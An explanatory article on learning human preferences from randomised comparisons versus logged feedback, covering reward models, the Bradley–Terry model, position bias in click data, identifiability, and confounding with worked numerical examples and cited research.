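# Learning preferences from randomised comparisons and from logged feedback

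## How preference feedback is collected and used

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their reactions to what it shows them. Search engines, advertising networks and chat assistants all rely on it. A reaction may be a click, a star rating, a thumbs-up or a vote for one of two answers. Some reactions come from experiments that randomise what each person sees, and others come from the routine logs of a running service, where the service or the user chose what the person saw. The two kinds of record can look alike in a database but support different conclusions.

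### Ranking models and reward models

A ranking model takes a query and a set of candidate items, scores each item and sorts the items by score. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims trained one on clicks, because expert judgements of relevance are expensive and users seldom volunteer explicit feedback. The model described each match between a query and a document by features, such as the number of words the two share, and scored the document by a weighted sum of these features. Each log entry held the query, the ranking the user received and the links the user clicked. From these entries Joachims extracted statements that one document belongs above another for a given query, then looked for weights that violated as few of them as possible. After training on a couple of hundred examples, the search tool served its particular group of users better than Google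 did.

A reward model also assigns scores, usually to text, but engineers use its scores to train another model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual construction, in which engineers add a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. They train it on pairs of responses in which a person chose one and rejected the other, so that the chosen response gets the higher number. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty ChatGPT update, the company then gives the language model it is training a prompt, rates the responses using one or more reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely.

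In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), crowdworkers talked with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and picked the one to continue with. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) used labels from about 40 hired contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. So even a very good reward model will often fail to predict what a particular person chooses. Lambert also describes outcome reward models, which learn from single answers marked correct or incorrect rather than from pairs.

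Both kinds of model have to predict preferences for items that nobody has judged yet, because users type new queries and a language model in training keeps writing new text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that a preference dataset covers only a small subset of the possible prompts and responses, and that often no more than one person has scored each. How the data were collected matters because the model has to learn which features of an item people were responding to, not just reproduce the recorded votes.

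### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard bridge from votes to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score s, and makes the chance that one option beats another depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B three times in four, and B over answer C three times in four. Odds of three to one correspond to a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. If C's score is 0, then B's is 1.1 and A's is 2.2. The gap of 2.2 between A and C means odds of nine to one, so the model predicts that people would choose A over C 90% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two.

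To fit a reward model, engineers adjust its scores to minimise the total of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the choices people made. In the example, a vote for A over B adds −ln 0.75, about 0.29, to the total, while a vote for B adds −ln 0.25, about 1.39. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward, and treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complex process. The approximation fails if, for example, most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can reproduce their votes.

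The scores also have no natural zero. Adding 100 to all three scores in the example changes none of the predicted votes, so a reward model can rank two terrible answers correctly without indicating that both are terrible. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous language models, has a "both are bad" button that lets them reject both answers instead of ranking them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, followed pairs of unchanged models on the site and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, although the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

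### Some terms from causal inference

Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies what would happen if circumstances were different, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply its vocabulary to preference data. A *potential outcome* is the response a person would give on seeing a particular item or pair, whether or not they ever see it. For example, a reader who was shown headline A also has an unobserved potential outcome for headline B, either a click or no click. Predicting reactions to new items means estimating such unobserved potential outcomes.

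*Confounding* arises when a common cause affects both what people see and how they respond. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask a chat assistant about niche topics and get answers full of jargon, which they like, so a model trained on their votes may predict that people in general like it too. Random assignment removes this kind of association because what people see no longer depends on their expertise or taste.

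The *logging policy* is the rule a system used to choose what to show while it was recording the data, for instance "put the film with the highest predicted rating at the top". A *propensity* is the probability that, in a given context, a person was shown an item, noticed it or gave feedback on it. If a site shows an advertisement to nine visitors in ten, the propensity of display is 0.9. *Overlap* means that every option of interest had some chance of being shown to every kind of person. A service that never offers horror films to its older subscribers lacks overlap, and its log contains no data on how they would have reacted.

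Feedback from lists is also subject to *position bias*, the tendency to notice and click items because of where they appear. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) secretly swapped Google's top two results for some participants. When independent judges considered the lower result more relevant, participants clicked the upper result alone ten times and the lower result alone seven times. The participants were a handful of students, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

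A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. If every visitor saw headline A, no number of additional visitors shown A would be enough to learn about headline B. *Off-policy learning* means training or testing a new system on data that an older one recorded, as when a shop uses last year's clicks to choose this year's recommendation rule. *Inverse propensity weighting* is a common way to correct for uneven exposure. It weights each record in proportion to one over its propensity, the probability that the item was shown, so an item that had a one in ten chance of appearing gets ten times the weight of an item that was certain to appear.

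### Pairing and randomising are separate choices

Anyone who collects feedback decides whether people respond to a pair of options or to a single item, and whether what they see is chosen at random. Discussions of preference data easily conflate these two decisions.

| | Chance decides what people see, or where | The system or the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback on a pair** | A choice between two answers side by side, in random order or from a random draw | A search result the user clicked, preferred to one the user skipped |
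| **Feedback on one item** | An A/B test in which each user sees one version | An ordinary click, rating or thumbs-up |

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, the platform draws two models at random to answer it, and the visitor votes before learning the models' names. The operators favour pairs of models with similar performance, because more votes are needed to tell them apart, but they know the probability of each pair and weight the votes accordingly (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). Showing the answers in random order is a further precaution, since people may systematically favour the one on the left. Joachims and colleagues took this precaution when they gathered their independent judgements, shuffling the search results before asking judges to rank them.

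The Arena picks the models at random, but visitors write their own questions. The votes therefore compare two models fairly only on the questions that Arena visitors bring, and the medical experts in the earlier example could still distort a reward model trained on those votes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar reserve the term "gold standard" for experiments that randomly allocate prompts and responses together across a representative population.

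A standard A/B test randomly assigns each user to one version of a product and doesn't ask anyone to compare versions. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports 16,871 live traffic experiments in 2023. Google turns on a new feature for a small share of people, usually 0.1% at first, and compares them with a control group on measures such as what they click, how long they take to click and how often they abandon a query. This design is more complicated for chat assistants because users adapt what they type to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that the user and the model together generate the prompts in such a test, so the result describes each model's performance on a mix of prompts it helped produce.

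Preference pairs can also be inferred from a log without an experiment. One user in Joachims's data searched for "support vector machine" and clicked the first, third and seventh links. If people read from the top, this user must have passed over the second link before clicking the third, which suggests a preference for the third. By the same reasoning, the seventh link is preferred to the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. The first click yields no preference because no link was above it. When Joachims and colleagues later tested the rule, its preferences matched those of human judges 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. That is a good result for data that cost almost nothing to collect. However, the search engine's ranking determined which results could be compared, and the rule can only produce preferences for a lower link over a higher one.

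Ordinary clicks and thumbs-up are reactions to a single item that the system or the user selected, so they involve neither comparison nor randomisation. A user who reads an answer and moves on gives no rating. OpenAI nevertheless says thumbs data is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it added a reward signal based on such data to the April 2025 ChatGPT update.

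Much of the feedback used to train reward models falls between randomised comparisons and logged feedback. Language models and image generators produce their output partly by chance, so the set of responses a person compares is partly random. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures per request. According to the 2025 version of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the company trains on which one the user selects. But the request isn't randomised, because the user writes it, and the pictures differ only in the ways the generator happens to vary them.

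### Two designs called "A/B"

The label "A/B" covers two designs. In one, each person sees both options and states a preference. In the other, one group sees A, another sees B, and the analyst compares the groups. Google uses both. Besides its live traffic experiments, it counted 124,942 side-by-side experiments in 2023, in which hired raters looked at search results with and without a proposed change and said which they preferred. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests A New Version Of AI Mode* (2025) reported that Google was also showing some searchers two AI-written responses and asking them to choose. OpenAI's "A/B tests" mix the two designs, drawing on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage patterns and side-by-side preferences from small numbers of users.

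A side-by-side test estimates the probability that a person who sees both options picks A, whereas a test between groups estimates the average outcome if everyone saw A minus the average outcome if everyone saw B. The two tests can favour different options even when every individual is perfectly consistent. Suppose six people would rate A at 7 and B at 6, while four would rate A at 3 and B at 9. A wins 60% of the side-by-side votes, but B wins between groups with an average of 7.2 against 5.4, because the average depends on how strongly people feel.

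People's preference between two options can reverse depending on whether they see the options together or separately. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, review an experiment in which participants said what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5; the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Participants who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. Those who saw only one offered $26,800 to the experienced candidate and $32,700 to the other. Hsee and colleagues favour the explanation that a count of programs means little without another count to compare it with, whereas anyone can recognise a high grade. Everyone answered the same question about salary, so a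 change in the question cannot explain the reversal. A win in an A/B test where each person sees both options is therefore weak evidence of a win in one where each person sees only one, and vice versa.

When a model learns more from one set of feedback than from another, it can be hard to tell why. Suppose a company stops training on thumbs-up logs, switches to randomised side-by-side votes, and gets a reward model that predicts better on new cases. Users now compare two answers instead of rating one, and the answers are chosen at random instead of by the logging policy. The new answers may also vary in ways the old ones did not. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that complete answers tend to be long. If they were always long, no number of votes could show whether people wanted completeness or length, but a few short, complete answers would help distinguish the two. Explaining the reward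 model's improvement therefore requires measuring separately the effects of pairing, randomising, and using answers whose features vary more independently.

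## What logs cannot reveal without randomisation

Suppose a chat assistant gives either detailed or short answers and records whether each user approves. Half of its users are experts and half are novices. Experts approve of detailed answers 80% of the time and short ones 85% of the time. Novices approve of detailed answers 40% of the time and short ones 50% of the time. Both groups like short answers better, but the assistant gives detailed answers to 90% of experts and only 10% of novices.

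In this example, the log covers 1,000 experts and 1,000 novices. Of those who receive detailed answers, 720 of 900 experts and 40 of 100 novices approve, for a total of 760 approvals out of 1,000. Of those who receive short answers, 85 of 100 experts and 450 of 900 novices approve, for a total of 535 out of 1,000.

| | Experts | Novices | Approval in the log | Approval if everyone got this answer |
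|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detailed answers** | 80% | 40% | 76% | 60% |
| **Short answers** | 85% | 50% | 53.5% | 67.5% |

An engineer who looks only at the log's totals sees that detailed answers have an approval rate 22.5 points higher than short ones, and gives everyone detailed answers. Approval across the service then falls from 64.75% to 60%, whereas giving everyone short answers would have raised it to 67.5%. Detailed answers did well in the log because nearly all of them went to experts, who approve of most answers.

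*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern reverses when the data are split into groups, from the advertising logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing. The researchers compared 2,000 result pages with a weak top advertisement, meaning one with a low predicted chance of a click, with 2,000 pages with a strong one. Users clicked the second advertisement on 6.2% of the pages with a weak top advertisement and 7.5% of the pages with a strong one, as if a strong advertisement helped the one below it. The pattern reversed when the researchers split the pages by the second advertisement's own predicted chance of a click. Where that chance was low, users clicked the second advertisement on 5.1% of pages with a weak top advertisement and 4.8% of pages with a strong one. Where it was high, the figures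 were 18.1% and 15.6%. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that people making commercial searches click more on advertisements in every position. The numbers are small (the 18.1% is 32 clicks on 176 pages), so chance could account for much of these differences. Bottou and colleagues also warn that an unrecorded variable might reverse the conclusion again.

Splitting the data works only for traits recorded in the log. If the assistant records who is an expert, an analyst can compare answers within each group, or weight the groups back to their true sizes and get the correct approval rates of 60% for detailed answers and 67.5% for short ones. If it doesn't, the same log could have come from a population in which expertise makes no difference and everyone approves of detailed answers 76% of the time and short ones 53.5% of the time. Detailed answers are the better choice for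 only one of these populations, so no amount of this data can show which kind to use.

Randomising by coin toss for each user would have distinguished the two populations. Randomisation works even for traits that nobody has thought of, which is why Bottou and colleagues call randomised experiments arguably the only correct solution to unknown confounders.

### Conditions for a causal reading

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out three conditions under which recorded choices between two answers show what people in general would choose.

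- *Consistency* means that the recorded choice is the one the person would make whenever they saw that prompt and those two answers. It fails if, for instance, people lean towards the answer on the left and the log omits the order.
- *Unconfoundedness* means that no unrecorded trait influences both what people see and what they choose. The assistant in the example violates this condition, because expertise influences both.
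- *Positivity* means that every combination of a prompt and two answers has some chance of appearing.

Write L(x; y, y′) for a person's potential choice between answers y and y′ to prompt x, with 1 for choosing y and 0 for choosing y′. If all three conditions hold, then

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | x, y, y′]

The left side is the share of the whole population that would choose y. The right side is the share who chose y among the people who saw that combination, which anyone with the log can calculate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this share determines the gap between the two answers' scores, but not the scores themselves.

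If the log records a confounding trait, the conditions only need to hold within each group of people who share that trait. Positivity within each group is called the overlap condition. The assistant narrowly satisfies it, because one novice in ten gets a detailed answer.

For free text, positivity cannot hold literally, since there are far more possible prompts and answers than there will ever be votes. Any reward model therefore also relies on the assumption that a limited set of underlying features, such as length or accuracy, determines what people like. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Weaker ones may be enough when the data come from several environments.

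### When users write their own prompts

When people judge answers to their own questions, their background influences what they see. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that the unconfoundedness condition concerns who judges the texts, not what the texts contain, so it fails here even if the answers are random.

Suppose 90% of people who ask about a certain drug interaction are experts. The assistant shows each of them a technical answer and a plain one. Experts choose the technical answer 70% of the time and novices choose it 20% of the time, so the technical answer wins 65% of the votes. If the people asking had matched the whole user base, which is half expert and half novice, it would have won only 45%.

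Because the answers shown were chosen at random, the 65% is a sound estimate of what people who ask this question prefer, and an assistant that will keep answering the same people should use it. Problems arise when someone applies the result to other people. For example, a hospital might put the assistant on its website for patients, or a reward model might learn from the experts' votes that technical language is good and apply that to novices' questions. More votes of the same kind would make the 65% more precise but would not solve this problem.

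One remedy is to assign prompts to people at random as well. Expertise would still influence people's votes but not which prompts they judged, so the technical answer would get its 45%. That average would still hide a sharp disagreement between the two groups. Another drawback is that people would be judging answers to questions they never wanted to ask. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest also collecting information about users' aims, such as by asking them to explain their choices or by using their past interactions. An analyst could then separate the experts' votes from the novices', provided enough novices had asked the question.

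### Clicks combine notice and relevance

Because of position bias, search logs have a similar problem even when every user wants the same thing. Researchers usually model the bias with the *examination hypothesis*, which treats a click as requiring both notice and relevance:

P(click) = P(the user notices that rank) × P(the document is relevant)

The rate at which users click a document is the product of how often they notice it and its relevance, meaning the chance that they click it once they notice it. The log records only the clicks. Suppose a search engine always puts document A first and document B second, and users click A on 20% of searches and B on 10%. If users notice both ranks equally often, A is twice as relevant as B. If they notice the second rank half as often as the first, the two documents are equally relevant. If they notice it a quarter as often, B is twice as relevant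 as A. All three explanations fit the click rates exactly, and logging more searches with the documents in the same order would not help distinguish between them.

The engineers can find out which explanation is right by swapping the two documents. When B appears first, its click rate will be 10% under the first explanation, 20% under the second and 40% under the third. Once the engineers know the ratio of how often users notice the two ranks, they can apply it to every other document at those ranks.

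Swapping documents can leave their order unknown if the swaps happen at the wrong ranks. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (Oosterhuis, 2022) gives an example with four documents and two rankings. Documents A and B trade places at ranks 1 and 2, and C and D trade places at ranks 3 and 4. If users always notice rank 1, the click rates fix A's relevance at 0.9 and B's at 0.8, and show that C is twice as relevant as D. But C's relevance could be 0.5, which puts it below both A and B, or 1.0, which puts it above them. Both values fit the same click rates, because C and D could be more relevant but noticed less often. Adding one ranking with C or D in the top two would remove the ambiguity, given enough clicks to measure the result.

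Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) generalised this observation into a theorem in *Identifiability Matters*. The theorem uses a graph in which each point is a rank, and a line joins two ranks whenever the same document, or one with identical features, has appeared at both. The clicks determine the documents' relative relevance if and only if this graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines links every pair of ranks.

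If a document appears at two ranks, its click rates there give the ratio between the chances that users notice each rank. Multiplying these ratios along a path in the graph gives the ratio between any two ranks on it. If the graph falls into two separate parts, doubling the relevance of every document in one part and halving the chance of notice at each of its ranks leaves every predicted click rate unchanged. In Oosterhuis's example, ranks 1 and 2 form one part and ranks 3 and 4 form the other.

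A model can therefore predict clicks perfectly and still rank documents badly. Chen and colleagues simulated clicks on a dataset whose graph had two separate parts, and trained ranking models on it with three standard methods. The error in predicted click rates was below one in a hundred million for all three, but the correlation between estimated and true relevance was only 0.58, 0.71 and 0.83. Extra clicks didn't help, but adding one swap to connect the two parts raised the correlations to between 0.98 and 1. A graph with K separate parts needs only K − 1 swaps, far fewer than in the usual experiments, which shuffle results across all queries.

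The theorem applies to rank and to any other circumstances that affect whether users notice a result, such as its format or the type of device. Adding circumstances makes the model of user behaviour more realistic, but it also divides the data more finely, so the graph is more likely to be disconnected. When Chen and colleagues considered rank alone, the graphs for two benchmark datasets from the search industry were both connected. Adding 20 artificial context types disconnected one graph, and adding 200 disconnected the other. TianGong-ST, a large dataset of real searches, has 20,704 combinations of rank and result type, and its graph had 2,900 separate parts.

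If a swap is impossible, an analyst can join the parts of the graph by assuming that users notice two neighbouring ranks equally often. In the two-part simulation, this gave a correlation of 0.975 with true relevance. The result gets worse as the merged ranks become less alike.

All of this depends on the examination hypothesis. If users look over the whole page and choose the best result, a document's click rate depends on its competitors as well as on its own relevance and whether users notice it. Oosterhuis proved that methods which correct individual clicks and then average them cannot recover relevance from such clicks, however much data they have. These methods work only if click rates rise linearly with relevance, but when documents compete for clicks, a document's click rate levels off as it becomes more relevant than the others.

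### Learning from similar documents

Search engines rarely show the same document at many different ranks for the same query, but they often show similar documents at different ranks. In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) examined whether this similarity can replace swapping documents between ranks. They studied *two-tower models*, which companies such as Airbnb, Yandex and YouTube have used. One tower estimates relevance from a document's features, and the other estimates the effect of its rank. Engineers train both towers together to predict clicks, then discard the rank tower and sort new results by estimated relevance.

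The model adds the two effects instead of multiplying them. For document d at rank k,

P(click) = σ(θ(k) + γ(d)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ(k) is the effect of the rank and γ(d) is the relevance of the document, both in log-odds. A click rate of 20% corresponds to a sum of −1.39, and a rate of 10% to −2.20.

If θ(k) rises by Δ(k) and the relevance of every document at rank k falls by the same amount, the sums stay the same, and so do the predicted clicks. If each document appears at only one rank, the analyst can choose a different Δ for every rank. In the example with documents A and B, the gap of 0.81 between the two sums could come entirely from rank, entirely from relevance, or from any mixture.

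Suppose instead that one document appears at both rank 1 and rank 2. Its relevance is a single number, so the shifts at the two ranks must be equal, Δ(1) = Δ(2). If a chain of such documents links all the ranks, every Δ must be equal. The one remaining shift applies equally to all documents, so it doesn't change their order, and setting θ(1) to zero removes it. This is the same condition as Chen and colleagues' connected graph, with addition in place of multiplication.

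To extend the argument to similar documents, let the relevance tower be a function r(x) of a document's features x, and let r′ be another function that predicts the same clicks. Take a document with features x₁ at rank 1 and a similar document with features x₂ at rank 2. Then r(x₁) − r′(x₁) = Δ(1) and r(x₂) − r′(x₂) = Δ(2). Suppose neither function can change by more than L for each unit of distance between two sets of features. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

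|Δ(1) − Δ(2)| ≤ 2L × (distance between x₁ and x₂)

The more similar the two documents are, the less the two shifts can differ. Hager and colleagues conclude that overlapping features can approximately identify the model without swaps, as long as the overlaps link all the ranks.

Both quantities can be hard to keep small in practice. Documents become less alike as engineers describe them with more features, so the distance grows. A deep neural network can also give very different scores to nearly identical documents, which makes L large and the bound useless. Hager and colleagues therefore suggest using fewer features and simpler networks when randomised data are unavailable. However, a model that is too simple may fail to describe what users want.

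### When the model is wrong

Earlier researchers had noticed that two-tower models rank worse when they learn from clicks on a better search engine's results. Some blamed confounding, since a good search engine puts relevant documents at the top, which makes rank and relevance hard to separate. Hager and colleagues found this explanation incomplete because the model already accounts for both rank and document features. They proved that if a model can reproduce users' true click rates and the data identify it, the logging policy does not affect what the model learns from unlimited data.

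The policy matters when the model is wrong. If the model cannot match every click rate, reducing some errors increases others, and training gives most weight to the combinations of document and rank that the policy showed most often. Suppose the model underestimates the appeal of certain documents that the search engine usually puts first. Training can reduce the error by attributing their extra clicks to rank 1, which distorts the estimates for every other document shown there.

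Hager and colleagues tested these claims in simulations based on 31,531 Bing queries, with 136 features for each document. They simulated a million user sessions for training and varied how often the search engine shuffled its results. When the models' assumptions about clicks matched the simulated users' behaviour, models that learned relevance from features recovered the true effect of rank even without shuffling. A model that learned a separate relevance score for each document failed to do so without shuffling, as the theory predicts, but succeeded once some results were shuffled.

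Three further tests each used a model that was wrong in a different way. In the first, the model could learn only straight-line relationships, while users' preferences followed curves. In the second, the search engine ranked documents using all 136 features, but the model was given only 100. In the third, the search engine sorted documents by human experts' relevance labels, which the available features cannot fully predict. All three models estimated the effect of rank wrongly, and the error grew as the search engine shuffled less. The error was just as large when the search engine put the worst documents first, so the cause is uneven placement rather than good ranking. Complete shuffling removed most, but not all, of the error. Weighting records by how rarely each document appeared at each rank also removed the ranking policy's contribution to the error, but only if the search engine did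 some shuffling.

The tests with missing features and expert labels resemble the opening example, in which the assistant responded to users' expertise but the log didn't record it. The expert-label test also casts doubt on some earlier findings, because the simulations behind them had sorted documents by the same labels. When Hager and colleagues replaced the labels with a ranking model trained on them, the effect of the logging policy shrank greatly. However, the simulated users always clicked according to the two-tower formula, so these results don't show what happens when real users behave differently.

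### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

A log that cannot identify a preference can still rule out some values for it. The economist Charles Manski derived the simplest limits in 1990, and *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) derives them for yes-or-no outcomes. The analyst keeps what the log contains and fills in everything missing with the most extreme possible values.

In the opening example, half of all users saw a detailed answer and 76% of them approved, which is 38% of all users. If everyone had seen a detailed answer, the approval rate could have been anywhere from 38%, if nobody in the other half approved, to 88%, if all of them did. The same calculation for short answers gives 26.75% to 76.75%. Short answers could therefore be anywhere from 61.25 percentage points worse than detailed ones to 38.75 points better. For two options and a yes-or-no outcome, this range is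 always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so these bounds alone can never show which option is better.

Extra assumptions narrow the range. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) discusses one: people who received one option would have had higher outcomes, on average, under either option. This is true of the assistant's users, since those who got detailed answers were mostly experts, and experts approve more of both kinds. Detailed answers would then have at most 76% approval across all users, and short answers at least 53.5%, so detailed answers could be ahead by at most 22.5 points, which is their lead in the log. If short answers had led in the log despite going to users who approve less of both kinds, the assumption would have been enough to show that short answers were better. However, the log cannot confirm the assumption, so the analyst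 needs some other reason to believe it.

Another approach is to work out how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the log's conclusion. According to *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), the idea goes back to a 1959 defence of the link between smoking and lung cancer by Cornfield and colleagues, who argued that confounding alone could not explain the link because nobody had found a factor capable of producing it. A modern version is the *E-value*, which VanderWeele and Ding proposed in 2017. If RR is the ratio of the two outcome rates and is greater than 1,

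E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the example, RR is 76 / 53.5 = 1.42, and the E-value is about 2.2. A hidden trait could account for the whole difference if it was 2.2 times as common among people who got detailed answers and made approval 2.2 times as likely. A trait with a stronger link to either the answer type or approval needs only a weaker link to the other. Experts are nine times as common among those who got detailed answers, and they are up to twice as likely as novices to approve. Expertise alone can therefore produce a ratio of up to 9 × 2 / (9 + 2 − 1) = 1.8, more than the log's 1.42.

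An analyst can also assume a limit on how strongly hidden traits influence what people see. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) expresses this limit as a number Γ, the largest factor by which a hidden trait may raise or lower the odds of being shown a given option. A Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding. In the example, if Γ is below about 1.94, detailed answers must be better, because hidden traits could not reverse their lead. Above 1.94, either kind could be better. The true Γ is 9, because experts get detailed answers with odds of nine to one, while the odds across all users are one to one. At that value, approval of detailed answers could lie anywhere between 42% and 87%, which is barely narrower than the range without assumptions.

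This method's weakness is that someone has to choose Γ, and the log doesn't determine its value. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes policymakers choosing Γ from their prior beliefs, but also shows how an experiment can inform the choice. In a study of job training, eligibility for the programme was random, but participation was not. The random eligibility gave separate bounds on the programme's effect, and the analysis used the smallest Γ whose lower bound was no higher than the experiment's.

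A service that only wants to improve on its current rule may not need to identify the effect. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) presents a method that searches for a rule that beats the current one even in the worst case the cap allows. Any rule it finds is an improvement, apart from sampling error, provided the hidden confounding is within the cap. If hidden confounding could be as strong as in the opening example, the engineer would have no such guarantee for switching everyone to detailed answers.

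### Using past experiments

Ordinary logs sometimes contain randomisation that was introduced for another purpose. Companies often compare two ranking systems in an A/B test, and the systems put many of the same documents at different ranks. Each search is randomly assigned to one of the systems, so the ranks at which those documents appear are also random. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, call the use of such data *intervention harvesting*.

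Suppose one ranking system puts a document first for some query and another puts it third. The analyst collects all the query–document pairs that the two systems placed at those two ranks, and divides their click rate at rank 3 by their click rate at rank 1. The documents are equally relevant in both cases, so relevance cancels out and the ratio measures how much less often users notice rank 3. If one system handled more searches, the analyst weights the clicks to compensate. Queries don't have to repeat, because the analyst can work out where the other system would have put each document.

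Agarwal and colleagues checked the method against deliberate swaps on a search engine for scientific papers. Over eleven weeks in 2018 they collected about 53,000 queries, using half for random swaps and half for harvesting from three ranking systems. The harvested estimates mostly fell within the swap experiment's margin of error, and their own margin was considerably smaller. The three systems gave the same rank to only 7% of documents, which left plenty of variation to harvest.

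Google Drive's search offered much less variation in ranking, since its two ranking systems gave identical top-five results for 75% of queries. With 877,689 queries, the harvested estimates still came close to those from a swap experiment. That comparison is less clean because the swaps took place at a different time and with a different ranking system. A method that estimated relevance and notice together from the same clicks, without using the random assignment, was substantially off, and raw click rates were further off. Both checks show that harvesting can replace deliberate swaps, but they assume that only rank affects whether a user notices a result and don't test that assumption.

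The method requires each ranking system to receive the same mix of queries and users. An A/B test guarantees this, but a series of upgrades does not. If a shop replaces its ranking system in December, its customers may click differently because they are looking for presents.

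## What comparing two options adds, apart from randomisation

Suppose two people rate a chat assistant's answers out of ten. Both think answer A is one point better than answer B, but one is strict and the other lenient.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict rater** | 5 | 4 |
| **Lenient rater** | 9 | 8 |

If the log holds only the strict rater's score for A and the lenient rater's score for B, B seems to lead by three points. Tossing a coin to decide who rates which answer corrects this on average. B would lead by three points half the time and A by five the other half, which averages to A's true lead of one point. But if either person rates both answers, A leads by one point every time, without a coin toss.

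### What cancels

The example treats a rating as a sum:

rating = u(answer) + a(person) + b(prompt) + noise

Here u is the quality of the answer, a is the person's generosity, and b is how easy the prompt is to answer well. Subtracting one person's ratings of two answers to the same prompt gives

rating of A − rating of B = u(A) − u(B) + noise

Anything that adds equally to both ratings cancels out of the difference between them, even if nobody recorded or thought of it. The same is true of votes under the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two scores. A vote also removes differences in how widely people spread their ratings, because a rater who doubles every gap still picks the same winner. Such differences seem to be common. In a small study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated a simulated agent's behaviour and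 varied a great deal in how often they gave each rating and how many levels of the scale they used.

Pairing can therefore remove some confounding without randomisation. In the earlier example, an assistant gave detailed answers mostly to experts, and those answers had a higher approval rate in the log because experts approve of more answers of any kind. If most experts and most novices chose the short answer when they saw both, the short answer would get the most votes whatever the mix of users.

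### What does not cancel

Subtraction doesn't remove an influence that affects the two answers differently. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that a prompt's influence is rarely the same for both, and give the example of conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in a story. Suppose the ideal conciseness is 8 for a summary and 4 for a story, and an answer loses points equal to the square of its distance from the ideal. An answer with a conciseness of 8 then beats one with a conciseness of 4 by 16 points for a summary, and loses by 16 points for a story. A reward model that ignores the task would learn whichever preference was more common in its data.

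The same applies to differences between people. In the earlier drug-interaction example, everyone compared the technical answer with a plain one. This cancelled the experts' tendency to rate generously but not their preference for technical language, so the votes still overstated the technical answer's general appeal.

Order effects don't cancel either, because any bonus people give to the answer on the left goes to only one of the two. Suppose A's true lead is 0.5 in log-odds, which means it should win 62% of votes, and the bonus is 1. A then wins 82% of votes when it is on the left and 38% when it is on the right. Randomising the order brings the average to 60%, which is close to the true figure and, more importantly, correctly puts A ahead.

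Comparing two options also requires choosing which pairs to show. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that the comparisons must link all the items, directly or through other items, or the scores of separate groups cannot be put on one scale. If the comparisons are spread evenly over all possible pairs, the total squared error in the scores grows with the square of the number of items. If each item is compared only with its neighbours in a long chain, the error grows at least with the cube, because small errors add up along the chain. In experiments on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, Shah and colleagues randomly assigned workers to five patterns of pairs, and the chain generally gave the worst estimates.

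### What a vote leaves out

Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, and when people only compare answers to the same prompt, the zero can differ from prompt to prompt. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) concludes that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts. An engineer therefore can't use the same minimum score for every prompt to decide whether an answer is good enough to send.

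Votes also don't record how strongly people prefer an option, so an option can win 60% of side-by-side votes and still have the lower average rating. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the gap between two options from the share of votes each one wins, so it gives that option a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, however strongly the other 40% prefer the alternative.

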